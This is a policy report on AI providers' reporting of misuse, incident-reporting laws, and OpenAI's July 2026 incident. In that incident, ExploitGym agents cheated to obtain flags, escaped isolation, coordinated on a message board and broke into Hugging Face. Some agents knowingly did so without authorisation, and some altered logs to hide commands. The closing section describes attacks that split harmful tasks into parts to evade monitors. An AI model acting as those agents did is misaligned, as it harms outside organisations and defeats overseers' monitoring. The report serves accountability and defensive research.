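Providers share technical indicators with others, warn victims, refer cases to the police without being asked, and answer legal demands. Sharing indicators usually reveals the least about users, because a provider can report the address of an attacker's server or the fingerprint of a malware file without handing over any conversations.

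OpenAI and Anthropic both leave themselves a lot of discretion over what they share. *Government Authority Data Disclosure*, published by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in OpenAI's privacy policy that lets the company share personal data with authorities and "industry peers" in compliance with the law. The clause sets no threshold for how serious a case must be. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had shared the findings of its October 2025 threat report with industry partners. Anthropic says it shares information "when relevant", which is just as flexible.

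Companies share some of this information through direct agreements and some through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum's members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) warned about distillation seven months before the agencies did. The Forum already offers part of what the agencies want, but its members are large developers, while many distillers use aggregators and small resellers.

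In August 2026, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* urged governments to strengthen existing channels for threat intelligence. It also asked AI companies to share "credible threat assessments" with governments, security firms and open-source maintainers. It didn't set a minimum for what each company should share.

Warning a victim requires more detail, because the victim has to know what to look for. Anthropic's consumer privacy policy permits such warnings. The version in force since 8 July 2026, reproduced by ConductAtlas, lets Anthropic share personal data if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. The clause doesn't require Anthropic to give a warning, and it sets no deadline. OpenAI's clause on authorities and other third parties would also allow a warning but not require one.

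Before a provider can warn a victim, it may have to work out who the victim is. An attacker's prompts might identify the target only by an internet address. The company that owns the address may also not believe a stranger's email about a break-in. An agency such as CISA or a national response team can help find the right person and vouch for the warning.

A warning can also start a legal deadline for the victim. Under the EU's data protection law, a company generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to report it. If nobody tells the company about the intruder, those 72 hours may not begin for months.

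### Referring a case to the police unasked

OpenAI's clearest criteria for going to the police concern violence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated systems flag conversations and trained staff review them in context. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation. If conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. It doesn't set out any comparable test for hacking.

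OpenAI had already loosened these criteria by then, after a case it did not report. In June 2025 it banned a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the account, and the company decided not to tell the police. In February 2026 the user killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026).

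In a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said the company hadn't seen credible and imminent planning in June. OpenAI had since accepted that a user might pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing in a chat. O'Leary said that if OpenAI found the same account now, it would refer it to the police. OpenAI also promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police.

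The letter also revealed a failure in OpenAI's monitoring. The attacker had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the authorities released the attacker's name. OpenAI had banned the first account without referring the case to the police, so they were unaware of the attacker, who was still able to use ChatGPT.

A lower threshold also has drawbacks. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, from a law firm critical of OpenAI, cites the company's argument that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. That is a fair concern when teenagers make vague threats, but a weaker reason not to refer a professional hacker, whose prompts may contain the names of the companies under attack.

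Anthropic's July policy is broader than OpenAI's test for violence. Anthropic may share personal data with law enforcement to comply with the law, prevent serious harm, address fraud or other illegal activity, or enforce its terms and protect people's rights and safety. A hacking case could easily meet any of these conditions, but the policy doesn't specify which cases Anthropic will refer.

Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says that the July changes apply only to consumer accounts. For a hacker who uses the API through a business account, the commercial terms apply instead. The insurance firm's brokers, for example, would have to check the firm's own privacy policy and its contract with Anthropic.

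### Answering a legal demand

The rules are much more precise when the police ask first. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), American police need a subpoena, court order or similar document to get account details such as a name, and a search warrant or its equivalent to get prompts and answers. The request must identify the account, the kinds of records and the period, and OpenAI provides only what the document specifies.

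Either company may also release data without such a document in an emergency that threatens death or serious physical injury. An attack that shut down a hospital's emergency department might qualify, but the theft of money or trade secrets wouldn't, however large the loss.

Before OpenAI discloses a user's data in response to a demand, it tells the user, unless the law forbids this. It makes exceptions for emergencies and for cases where notice would be counterproductive, such as when it could alert someone who has taken over the account.

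Police often need to secure records before they can get a warrant. OpenAI ordinarily keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, so if a victim discovers a break-in after six weeks, the relevant prompts may be gone. An agency can ask OpenAI to preserve an account's records for 90 days, with one possible 90-day extension, while it applies for a warrant. This request can't recover data that OpenAI has already deleted or never stored.

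Formal requests between countries add further delay, often taking months when a hacker can change accounts in minutes. OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company, which normally requires an order under Irish law. A German detective would generally have to go through the Irish authorities, though OpenAI sometimes accepts a foreign order directly.

OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* and Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* both cover the second half of 2025.

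| Type of request | OpenAI received | OpenAI disclosed data | Anthropic received | Anthropic disclosed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account details and other non-content data | 224 | 146 | 20 | 7 |
| Prompts and answers | 75 | 62 | 2 | 2 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Authorities make few requests for user data given how many people use these services, but the number is growing. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 620 non-content requests, 146 content requests and 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026. The totals cover every kind of investigation, so they don't show how many requests concerned hacking. They also exclude American national security orders. Anthropic reports those orders only in broad ranges and after a delay, and it received between 0 and 99 in 2024.

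Victims can also demand data through the courts. OpenAI accepts valid civil subpoenas and, where it legally can, notifies users before disclosing their data (OpenAI, 2026). A company could therefore sue an unknown hacker and ask the court to help identify the account holder.

### What the law allows providers to share

American privacy law can make it harder for a provider to share information about a customer with the government than with a competitor. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what companies that carry or store the public's messages can disclose. It isn't clear how far the act covers AI chats, although OpenAI and Anthropic both follow its procedure for preserving records. If the act applies, a provider needs an exception to volunteer the content of a conversation to anyone. Exceptions cover emergencies that threaten life and disclosures needed to protect the provider's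 own rights or property. The provider also needs an exception to give other account records to a government agency, but not to give them to a private company.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of this difficulty for technical indicators. It lets companies share them with agencies and each other, even where other laws would prohibit it, if they first remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. It also protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits over the sharing. But Congress let the act lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025 and then renewed it only for short periods, one of which ran to 30 September 2026. A provider therefore has to check that the protection is in force before relying on it.

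The 2015 act may not protect all sharing about distillation either. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms. Using stolen keys or trying to extract hidden reasoning probably doesn't fall under that exclusion. But a distiller who pays for ordinary subscriptions and saves the answers may be breaking only the terms, so providers who exchange that customer's details could lack the act's protection. This is one of the gaps the September advisory left open.

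Competition law is a lesser obstacle. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems, and the 2015 act added an explicit exemption. The exemption doesn't cover fixing prices or dividing up customers. Providers face less legal risk if they share an indicator and each decides for itself whether to ban an account than if they agree on whom to refuse.

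Under European data protection law, a company can have a legitimate interest in reporting a possible crime to the authorities in an individual case. This gives a provider much more support for reporting one hacker it has found than for sending an agency the prompts of everyone a classifier has flagged.

### When a provider has to report

In the United States, a company generally has no duty to report a customer's crime, and the 2015 act doesn't require companies to share indicators or warn victims. The main exception is child sexual abuse material, which online services must report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children under a federal law cited by ConductAtlas. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Anthropic made 15,079, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

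Newer laws require AI developers to report some incidents, but they define those incidents in very different ways.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A developer with over $500 million in annual revenue can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report.

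SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

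A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few specified things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in early 2026, its definitions closely follow California's, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine, or have good reason to believe, that it has occurred. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

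The EU AI Act covers a wider range of harm. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. A serious incident can involve death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for violations since August 2026.

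The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The deadline runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

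China imposes the broadest reporting duty. Article 14 of its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, covers providers that serve the public in mainland China, including through an API. A provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity must act against the user, keep records and report to the relevant authorities. The article sets no minimum level of harm and no deadline in hours or days.

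Separate Chinese rules on cybersecurity incidents took effect in November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a major incident. Most other companies have four hours to tell the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. These rules apply to the organisation whose network is affected, usually the victim of a hack.

### A customer who breaks into companies

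Suppose a provider finds that a customer has used its model to break into three companies. The customer chose the targets and approved each important step. The attacks caused $4 million in damage and exposed employees' records, but nobody was hurt and the provider's own systems were unaffected.

| Law | Recipient | Deadline | Status in December 2026 | Must the provider report this customer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
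| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | In force | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 | No, even after it takes effect |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | AI Office, and national authorities as appropriate | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, under the code | In force | Probably, if the break-ins are serious and the provider has signed |
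| China's generative AI measures | Relevant authorities | No fixed number of hours or days | In force | Yes, if the provider serves the public in mainland China |
| China's incident rules | Provincial internet regulator, for most companies | Four hours | In force | No, but a victim in China may have to |

In California, the case fails the test because the damage is far below $1 billion and because a person supervised the model. Even if the damage reached $2 billion, reporting would probably still be voluntary because a person approved the model's steps. GTG-1002's operators also approved each new step, so that case might have fallen outside the definition for the same reason.

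If the customer attacked a hospital instead and a patient died, California still wouldn't require a report. Nobody would have stolen the model's weights, the developer wouldn't have lost control of the model, and one death is too few to count as a catastrophe. The 24-hour rule wouldn't apply either, since it covers only incidents that already meet the definition. The provider could choose to call the police, and OpenAI might do so under its test for an imminent risk to others.

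It is less certain whether the European rules require a report. The code counts "cyberattacks" among serious cybersecurity breaches, which seems to cover break-ins carried out with a model. But its other example is the theft of model weights, so a provider could argue that the five-day deadline applies only to attacks on the provider itself. It would still have to consider whether the exposed records amount to a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or whether $4 million is serious harm to property. A cautious signatory would report within five days. A provider that hasn't signed the code has the same duty under the Act, but the Act doesn't set a number of days.

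China has the broadest duty to report hackers. The provider would have to report there even if the customer had caused only $4,000 in damage. The duty mostly affects Chinese companies. It doesn't cover Anthropic, for example, which has published most of the cases in this report, because Anthropic doesn't sell in China.

### Objections to more reporting

Some people fear that reporting turns providers into informers for the state. A detective normally needs a warrant to read someone's conversations with ChatGPT, but a provider that reports a case voluntarily can hand over part of them without one. Companies can reduce this risk by sharing indicators first and leaving the police to get a warrant for the conversations. This works well for most hacking cases, where the address of an attacker's server is often enough to begin an investigation, but less well for threats of violence, where the conversation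 may be the only evidence.

A law can also require reports without requiring surveillance. American providers must report child abuse material they discover, but the federal law doesn't require them to search for it. California's reporting duty also starts at discovery. The drawback is that a company that monitors less will find less to report.

The public can't easily judge how much providers already tell the police about their users. On their transparency pages, OpenAI and Anthropic publish the number of government demands they receive and of child safety reports they make, but not the number of cases they refer to the police on their own initiative. Publishing that number, broken down by type of crime, would reveal little to attackers.

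Agencies could also receive more reports than they can read. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about 63,000 a day. If it had reported every ban, the police would have had to separate suspected fraud and hacking from cases where someone had merely signed up from an unsupported country. Anthropic also reversed 42,000 of those bans on appeal, so some reports would have been about people it later cleared.

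These figures are a strong argument against requiring providers to report any illegal activity, as China does, but they don't justify California's $1 billion threshold. Lawmakers could require a report when a provider confirms that a customer has broken into somebody else's network. Anthropic's study of malicious cyber activity covered 832 accounts, which suggests that far fewer would be reported under such a rule, although the study left out cases with too little detail. Agencies could handle hundreds of such reports a year.

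The last objection to disclosure is that it helps attackers. A group that sees its server's address in a public report will move to another server, and the agencies have now told distillers to expect altered answers. The Chinese companies were apparently already checking for those, so that part of the warning may not have helped them much.

Agencies and companies can limit this problem by controlling who sees the information. Security organisations label documents under the Traffic Light Protocol, in which "red" restricts information to named recipients and "clear" allows anyone to share it. The September advisory was labelled clear, so DeepSeek and OpenAI could both read it. A provider can send new indicators to victims and partners under a stricter label and publish them once the attacker has moved on. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a developer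 can describe a weakness to the state without making it public.

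## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: attacks from a provider's own tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI had no customer to ban, and it had switched off most of the safeguards it applies to customers.

### What OpenAI was testing

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to write a working exploit. The agent proves that the exploit works by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some tasks seem impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another came from those 198.

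OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Two models took part in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model carried out most of it. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but the isolation failed, and agents began leaving messages for one another and reaching outside websites.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

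Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They seem to have done it mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Many had already worked out their flags by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the program didn't include this check, so the attack didn't improve their scores. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised and joined anyway, while others refused to take part.

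Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. Much like the thieves of API keys, they started with logins that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed online.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had received several warnings by then. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The people who led the response to a July security incident didn't know how significant these observations were.

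On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call responders said there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents overloaded a shared internal service and knocked it offline. Responders found that someone had gained administrator access to the service, so they rebuilt it and removed the exposed credentials. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

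OpenAI's monitoring had therefore raised alarms twice in the two weeks before the attack. Staff had seen some of the behaviour and allowed the tests to continue, so better detection alone might not have helped.

### Who discovered the break-in

Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped the attack, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

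On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network, where agents were now attacking OpenAI itself. Responders started shutting down the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI then told Hugging Face, a week after the intrusion ended, that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

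OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the attack on OpenAI's own network, but the alert did not indicate a connection to Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed the connection by comparing its evidence with Hugging Face's. Hugging Face published a 23-page account in late July, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had contributed to it.

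It is less clear when the authorities learned of OpenAI's role. The timeline in OpenAI's technical report does not mention notifying them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relayed a Politico report. Bonta's office could have heard from OpenAI directly or from the news. California's reporting law may not have required OpenAI to report the incident, since there is no sign that anyone was hurt.

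Safeguards on the leading models blocked Hugging Face's staff from using them to investigate the attack, so the staff used open-source models instead. OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack with few of those safeguards in place. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme.

### Safeguards for customers and for tests

| Safeguard | Ordinary customer use in July 2026 | The ExploitGym tests |
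|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals of hacking requests | Standard | Reduced |
| Classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests | On | Off |
| Standing instructions | In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, include staying within bounds | Short and generic |
| A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen | Available in Codex, and recommended | Off |

OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the classifiers. It wanted to know the most its models could do, and a hacking test is of little use if a classifier blocks the hacking. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that raises an alarm without blocking anything.

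OpenAI already had such monitors, which read a model's chain of thought as well as its actions. They covered many of its large training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents. In March, IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) described the coding monitor, which examined each session after it ended and sent suspicious ones for human review. OpenAI didn't run its reasoning monitors on the ExploitGym tests. It has since run a similar test with its safeguards set to observe without blocking, so it can evidently measure a model's full ability while monitoring it.

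Without these safeguards, OpenAI relied mainly on isolation to protect outsiders, with network alerts as a backup. A customer trying to attack Hugging Face through ChatGPT would have had to get past several unrelated checks.

### Would the production safeguards have prevented it?

On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that, based on retrospective testing, it believed its production safeguards at the time (those that protect customer use) "would have prevented" the incident. OpenAI has described several tests that support this claim to different degrees.

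OpenAI found that its classifiers would have flagged the agents' high-risk answers in ExploitGym as unsafe. The classifiers would have prevented the attack largely by blocking the hacking that OpenAI wanted the test to measure.

OpenAI also measured how often models tried to break into surrounding systems during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the models had the instructions and software that customers get, though OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, there would have been about seven instead of 700. Seven agents might have achieved very little, because the attack depended on hundreds of them sharing discoveries. But a single agent started the main message board, and over 50 others joined it within hours, so a few agents could still have caused a lot of trouble.

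In another test, OpenAI gave the reviewing model records of the attack, and the model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. The replay shows what the reviewer would have noticed, but not what the agents would have done after being blocked. These agents rarely gave up, so they might well have looked for an action the reviewer would accept instead of stopping.

The most impressive result is for chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's current system, as of August, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But by August OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the result may be weak evidence of how well they would handle other kinds. OpenAI also doesn't say how many false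 alarms the system would have raised in the same period. Someone would still have had to act on the alert, and in June the responders decided not to act on one.

METR also found that some agents had worked out how to make a log show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small instances of this. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors read, and that the agents wrote openly about the deception in their reasoning. A monitor that reads the reasoning should therefore detect this deception better than one that sees only commands, as long as models keep writing about it there.

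The tests make it likely that the production safeguards would have made the attack much smaller or stopped it early. They can't support the stronger claim that the safeguards would have prevented it, because nobody can repeat the July attack with the safeguards on. METR didn't assess that claim, since OpenAI's planned fixes and technical report were outside the scope of its investigation. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations of such incidents to examine whether a developer's fixes would address the causes.

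### What OpenAI had changed by November

OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July and locked away its weights. It also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and held back larger runs for longer. The largest run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI kept ExploitGym switched off after the attack and did not automatically resume less risky cybersecurity tests.

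OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. For Astra-class models, the rule covers all tool use. The new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

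OpenAI also now gives staff 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. In June, the responders let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to show that the alert was false to keep the test running.

High-risk tests can no longer reach the internet directly or through another service, though some can use stored copies of web pages. Other research can get live pages only with case-by-case approval. In November, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, said that OpenAI also trains its models offline, automatically stops the work if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert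 and the first shutdowns. If most of that time went on working out what was happening, the 30-minute rule will save far more time than a faster way to halt models.

OpenAI has also tried to make its models less likely to behave this way. It built a simulation of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went after the targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is a clear improvement on the behaviour that caused the July attack, but OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble that attack.

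OpenAI has made some commitments about disclosure too. In September, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of their most advanced training runs before continuing them. Its guidelines also cover investigations of incidents in which models act against their developers' intentions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, includes incident response and disclosure in its approach.

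### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the community at large. The state wants financial penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices.

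In its complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It says the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give investigators details of all the incidents. That count doesn't measure how serious the other incidents were. In July, OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack.

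The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's technical report says the company's own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, before the two companies connected their investigations.

OpenAI said it was working on the problem and that the lawsuit targets something "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* partly supports this, reporting that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed tests in which their models got into real organisations' systems. But a problem that every major developer faces is easier to foresee, so this response may help California's case as much as OpenAI's.

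In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". OpenAI could hardly have predicted the particular flaws the agents would use, since some were unknown even to the software's makers. But it had seen agents reach the internet in May and take over an internal service by early July, so another escape was much easier to predict. OpenAI concedes in the report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and says in a blog post of the same day that they "should have".

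The claim about production safeguards could also hurt OpenAI in court. If those safeguards would have prevented the attack, California can argue that OpenAI could have protected Hugging Face and chose not to. OpenAI can reply that using blocking classifiers would have ruined the test, but it will find it harder to explain why nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning.

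## Why no provider guarantees security

OpenAI said that its production safeguards would have prevented the July attack. That is a stronger claim than AI companies usually make in their contracts, where they promise reasonable effort at most and often add that they can't guarantee the result.

### What the companies promise

Stability AI, which develops image generators, tells users in its privacy policy that it can't guarantee hackers won't defeat its security. ConductAtlas' *Security Cannot Be Guaranteed* quotes the clause from a version updated in May 2026 and counts clauses of the same type at 292 of 352 platforms. That count is probably too high, because it includes a clause from the dating app Tinder that disclaims responsibility for what users post, which has little to do with hacking.

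OpenAI promised "commercially reasonable" measures to protect personal data in its 2025 privacy policy, but warned that no internet transmission is ever fully secure. Its December 2024 consumer terms offered the service "as is", with no warranty that content would be secure. They limited OpenAI's liability to $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms had the same $100 minimum but counted only six months of payments. Under these contracts, a subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. Large business customers can often negotiate higher limits and specific security commitments.

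These clauses cover the customer's data and the service the customer uses. They don't guarantee that other people won't misuse the model, and someone who loses money to a phishing email written with ChatGPT may have no contract with OpenAI.

### What the law requires

Data protection law applies to a company even if it disclaims liability, but the law doesn't require perfect security. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires security "appropriate to the risk", taking account of the available technology and its cost. California requires "reasonable" security for many kinds of personal information. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies whose security is unreasonably weak or that mislead customers about it. Guaranteeing perfect security would probably mislead customers, so companies have a legal reason as well as a financial one to avoid doing so.

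Under EU law, a customer can't win compensation just by proving that a break-in happened. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which hackers had broken into a Bulgarian tax agency's systems. The court held that the break-in alone didn't prove that the agency's security was inadequate, but that the agency had to prove its measures were appropriate. It also accepted that a person's fear of future misuse of their data can count as damage.

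American claimants usually have a harder time. Federal courts require evidence of concrete harm, and the risk that somebody might misuse leaked data later is often not enough for damages. California's privacy law lets people claim roughly $100 to $800 each without proving a loss, but only if poor security led to the theft of certain kinds of unencrypted data. These include a person's name with their medical information, but not a conversation about a novel.

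Suppose hackers steal the insurance firm's claim letters from its provider. The firm can sue if the provider broke a security commitment in their contract, though the contract's liability limit may mean the firm recovers much less than it lost. In Europe, the people named in the letters may also be able to claim against the firm, because it decided how to use their data. If the thief used a key the firm had left in its public code, the firm would have a much weaker case against the provider.

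### Could a provider keep such a promise?

Companies may refuse to guarantee security simply to save money, but there are also practical reasons to think no provider could keep such a guarantee. The argument applies only to services that still help honest customers, since a provider could prevent all misuse of its models by refusing every request. It has several premises, some much stronger than others.

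One reason no provider can guarantee security is that a person's intent is hard to read from a request. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) argues that a detector should give less weight to the user's stated purpose, which is easy to invent, and look at what the model has produced. A web page that records visitors' passwords works the same way whatever reason the user gave. But an authorised penetration tester might request the same page, so the output doesn't prove intent either.

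An AI agent can be misused even when its user is honest. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In some transcripts, the user was the attacker and had divided a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. In others, the user was honest, but the agent read a malicious instruction in something like an email. The study measured the probability that a monitor would rate a random harmful transcript as more suspicious than a random harmless one. For monitors that judged the agent's actions, this was 0.95 for divided tasks and 0.99 for planted instructions. For monitors that judged the content of the conversation, it was only 0.52 for planted instructions, barely better than chance.

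This premise holds for dual-use requests, and it means no filter that reads one prompt at a time can be perfect. But a provider can also check who the customer is, follow what the agent does and compare requests over weeks, so the rest of the argument has to show that this extra information isn't enough.

### Harmful work in harmless parts

GTG-1002 showed that attackers can divide a harmful task into small, ordinary-looking jobs. Isak and Dressman measured how much this helps. They gave nine AI models two harmful projects, one a phishing kit, and counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half of what the project needed. About 19% of attempts succeeded when the whole project came in a single prompt, 26% when the parts came one after another in a conversation, and 37% when each part came in a separate session. Dividing the work made little difference for two of the models.

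Their detector, Magnet, follows a user from one session to the next. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. An AI model then reads the answers from each session, without the user's prompts, and marks which components they contain. Magnet combines these marks into an inventory for the user:

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

Each v is a row of ones and zeros for one session, with a one for every component that appeared. V has a one for every component that appeared in any session. For example, if an attack needs four components and a user gets one in March, another in April and a third in May, V contains three of the four. Magnet flags the user once V contains a large enough share of any attack's components. Harmless or repeated sessions don't change V, so an attacker can't dilute the evidence with unrelated conversations.

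*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for attackers who spread their work over many accounts. An ordinary monitor first rates how suspicious each request is. The system then converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups it with similar requests from any account. When enough moderately suspicious requests collect in a group, a language model reviews the most suspicious ones together to determine whether they belong to an attack. The system adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

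| Detector | What it examines | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isak and Dressman's session check | One session at a time | 44.6% | 3.8% of flags |
| Isak and Dressman's compression detector | The 20 most suspicious messages in a user's history | 72.0% | 5.5% of flags |
| Magnet | The model's answers in all of a user's sessions | 75.0% | About 4.5% of flags |
| Brown and colleagues' ordinary monitor | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% of harmless conversations |
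| Brown and colleagues' cross-account monitor | Similar conversations from all accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% of harmless conversations |

The two studies used different attacks and counted false alarms differently, so their rates aren't comparable. In both, looking beyond a single conversation caught more attacks, but even the better detector missed at least a quarter of them.

False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice. Isak and Dressman tested Magnet on 336 scenarios. If half were harmless, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of those. At that rate, the provider in the earlier base-rate example, with 10 million accounts, would flag over 300,000 honest customers. The true figure might be lower, because some of the harmless scenarios were failed attacks, which look more suspicious than ordinary use.

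Brown and colleagues found that their monitor performed worse as the share of harmless conversations grew. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught 81% to 87% of attacks and raised false alarms in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The table shows the results at a hundred to one, and the ratio at a large provider is probably far higher. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor "does not solve" the problem.

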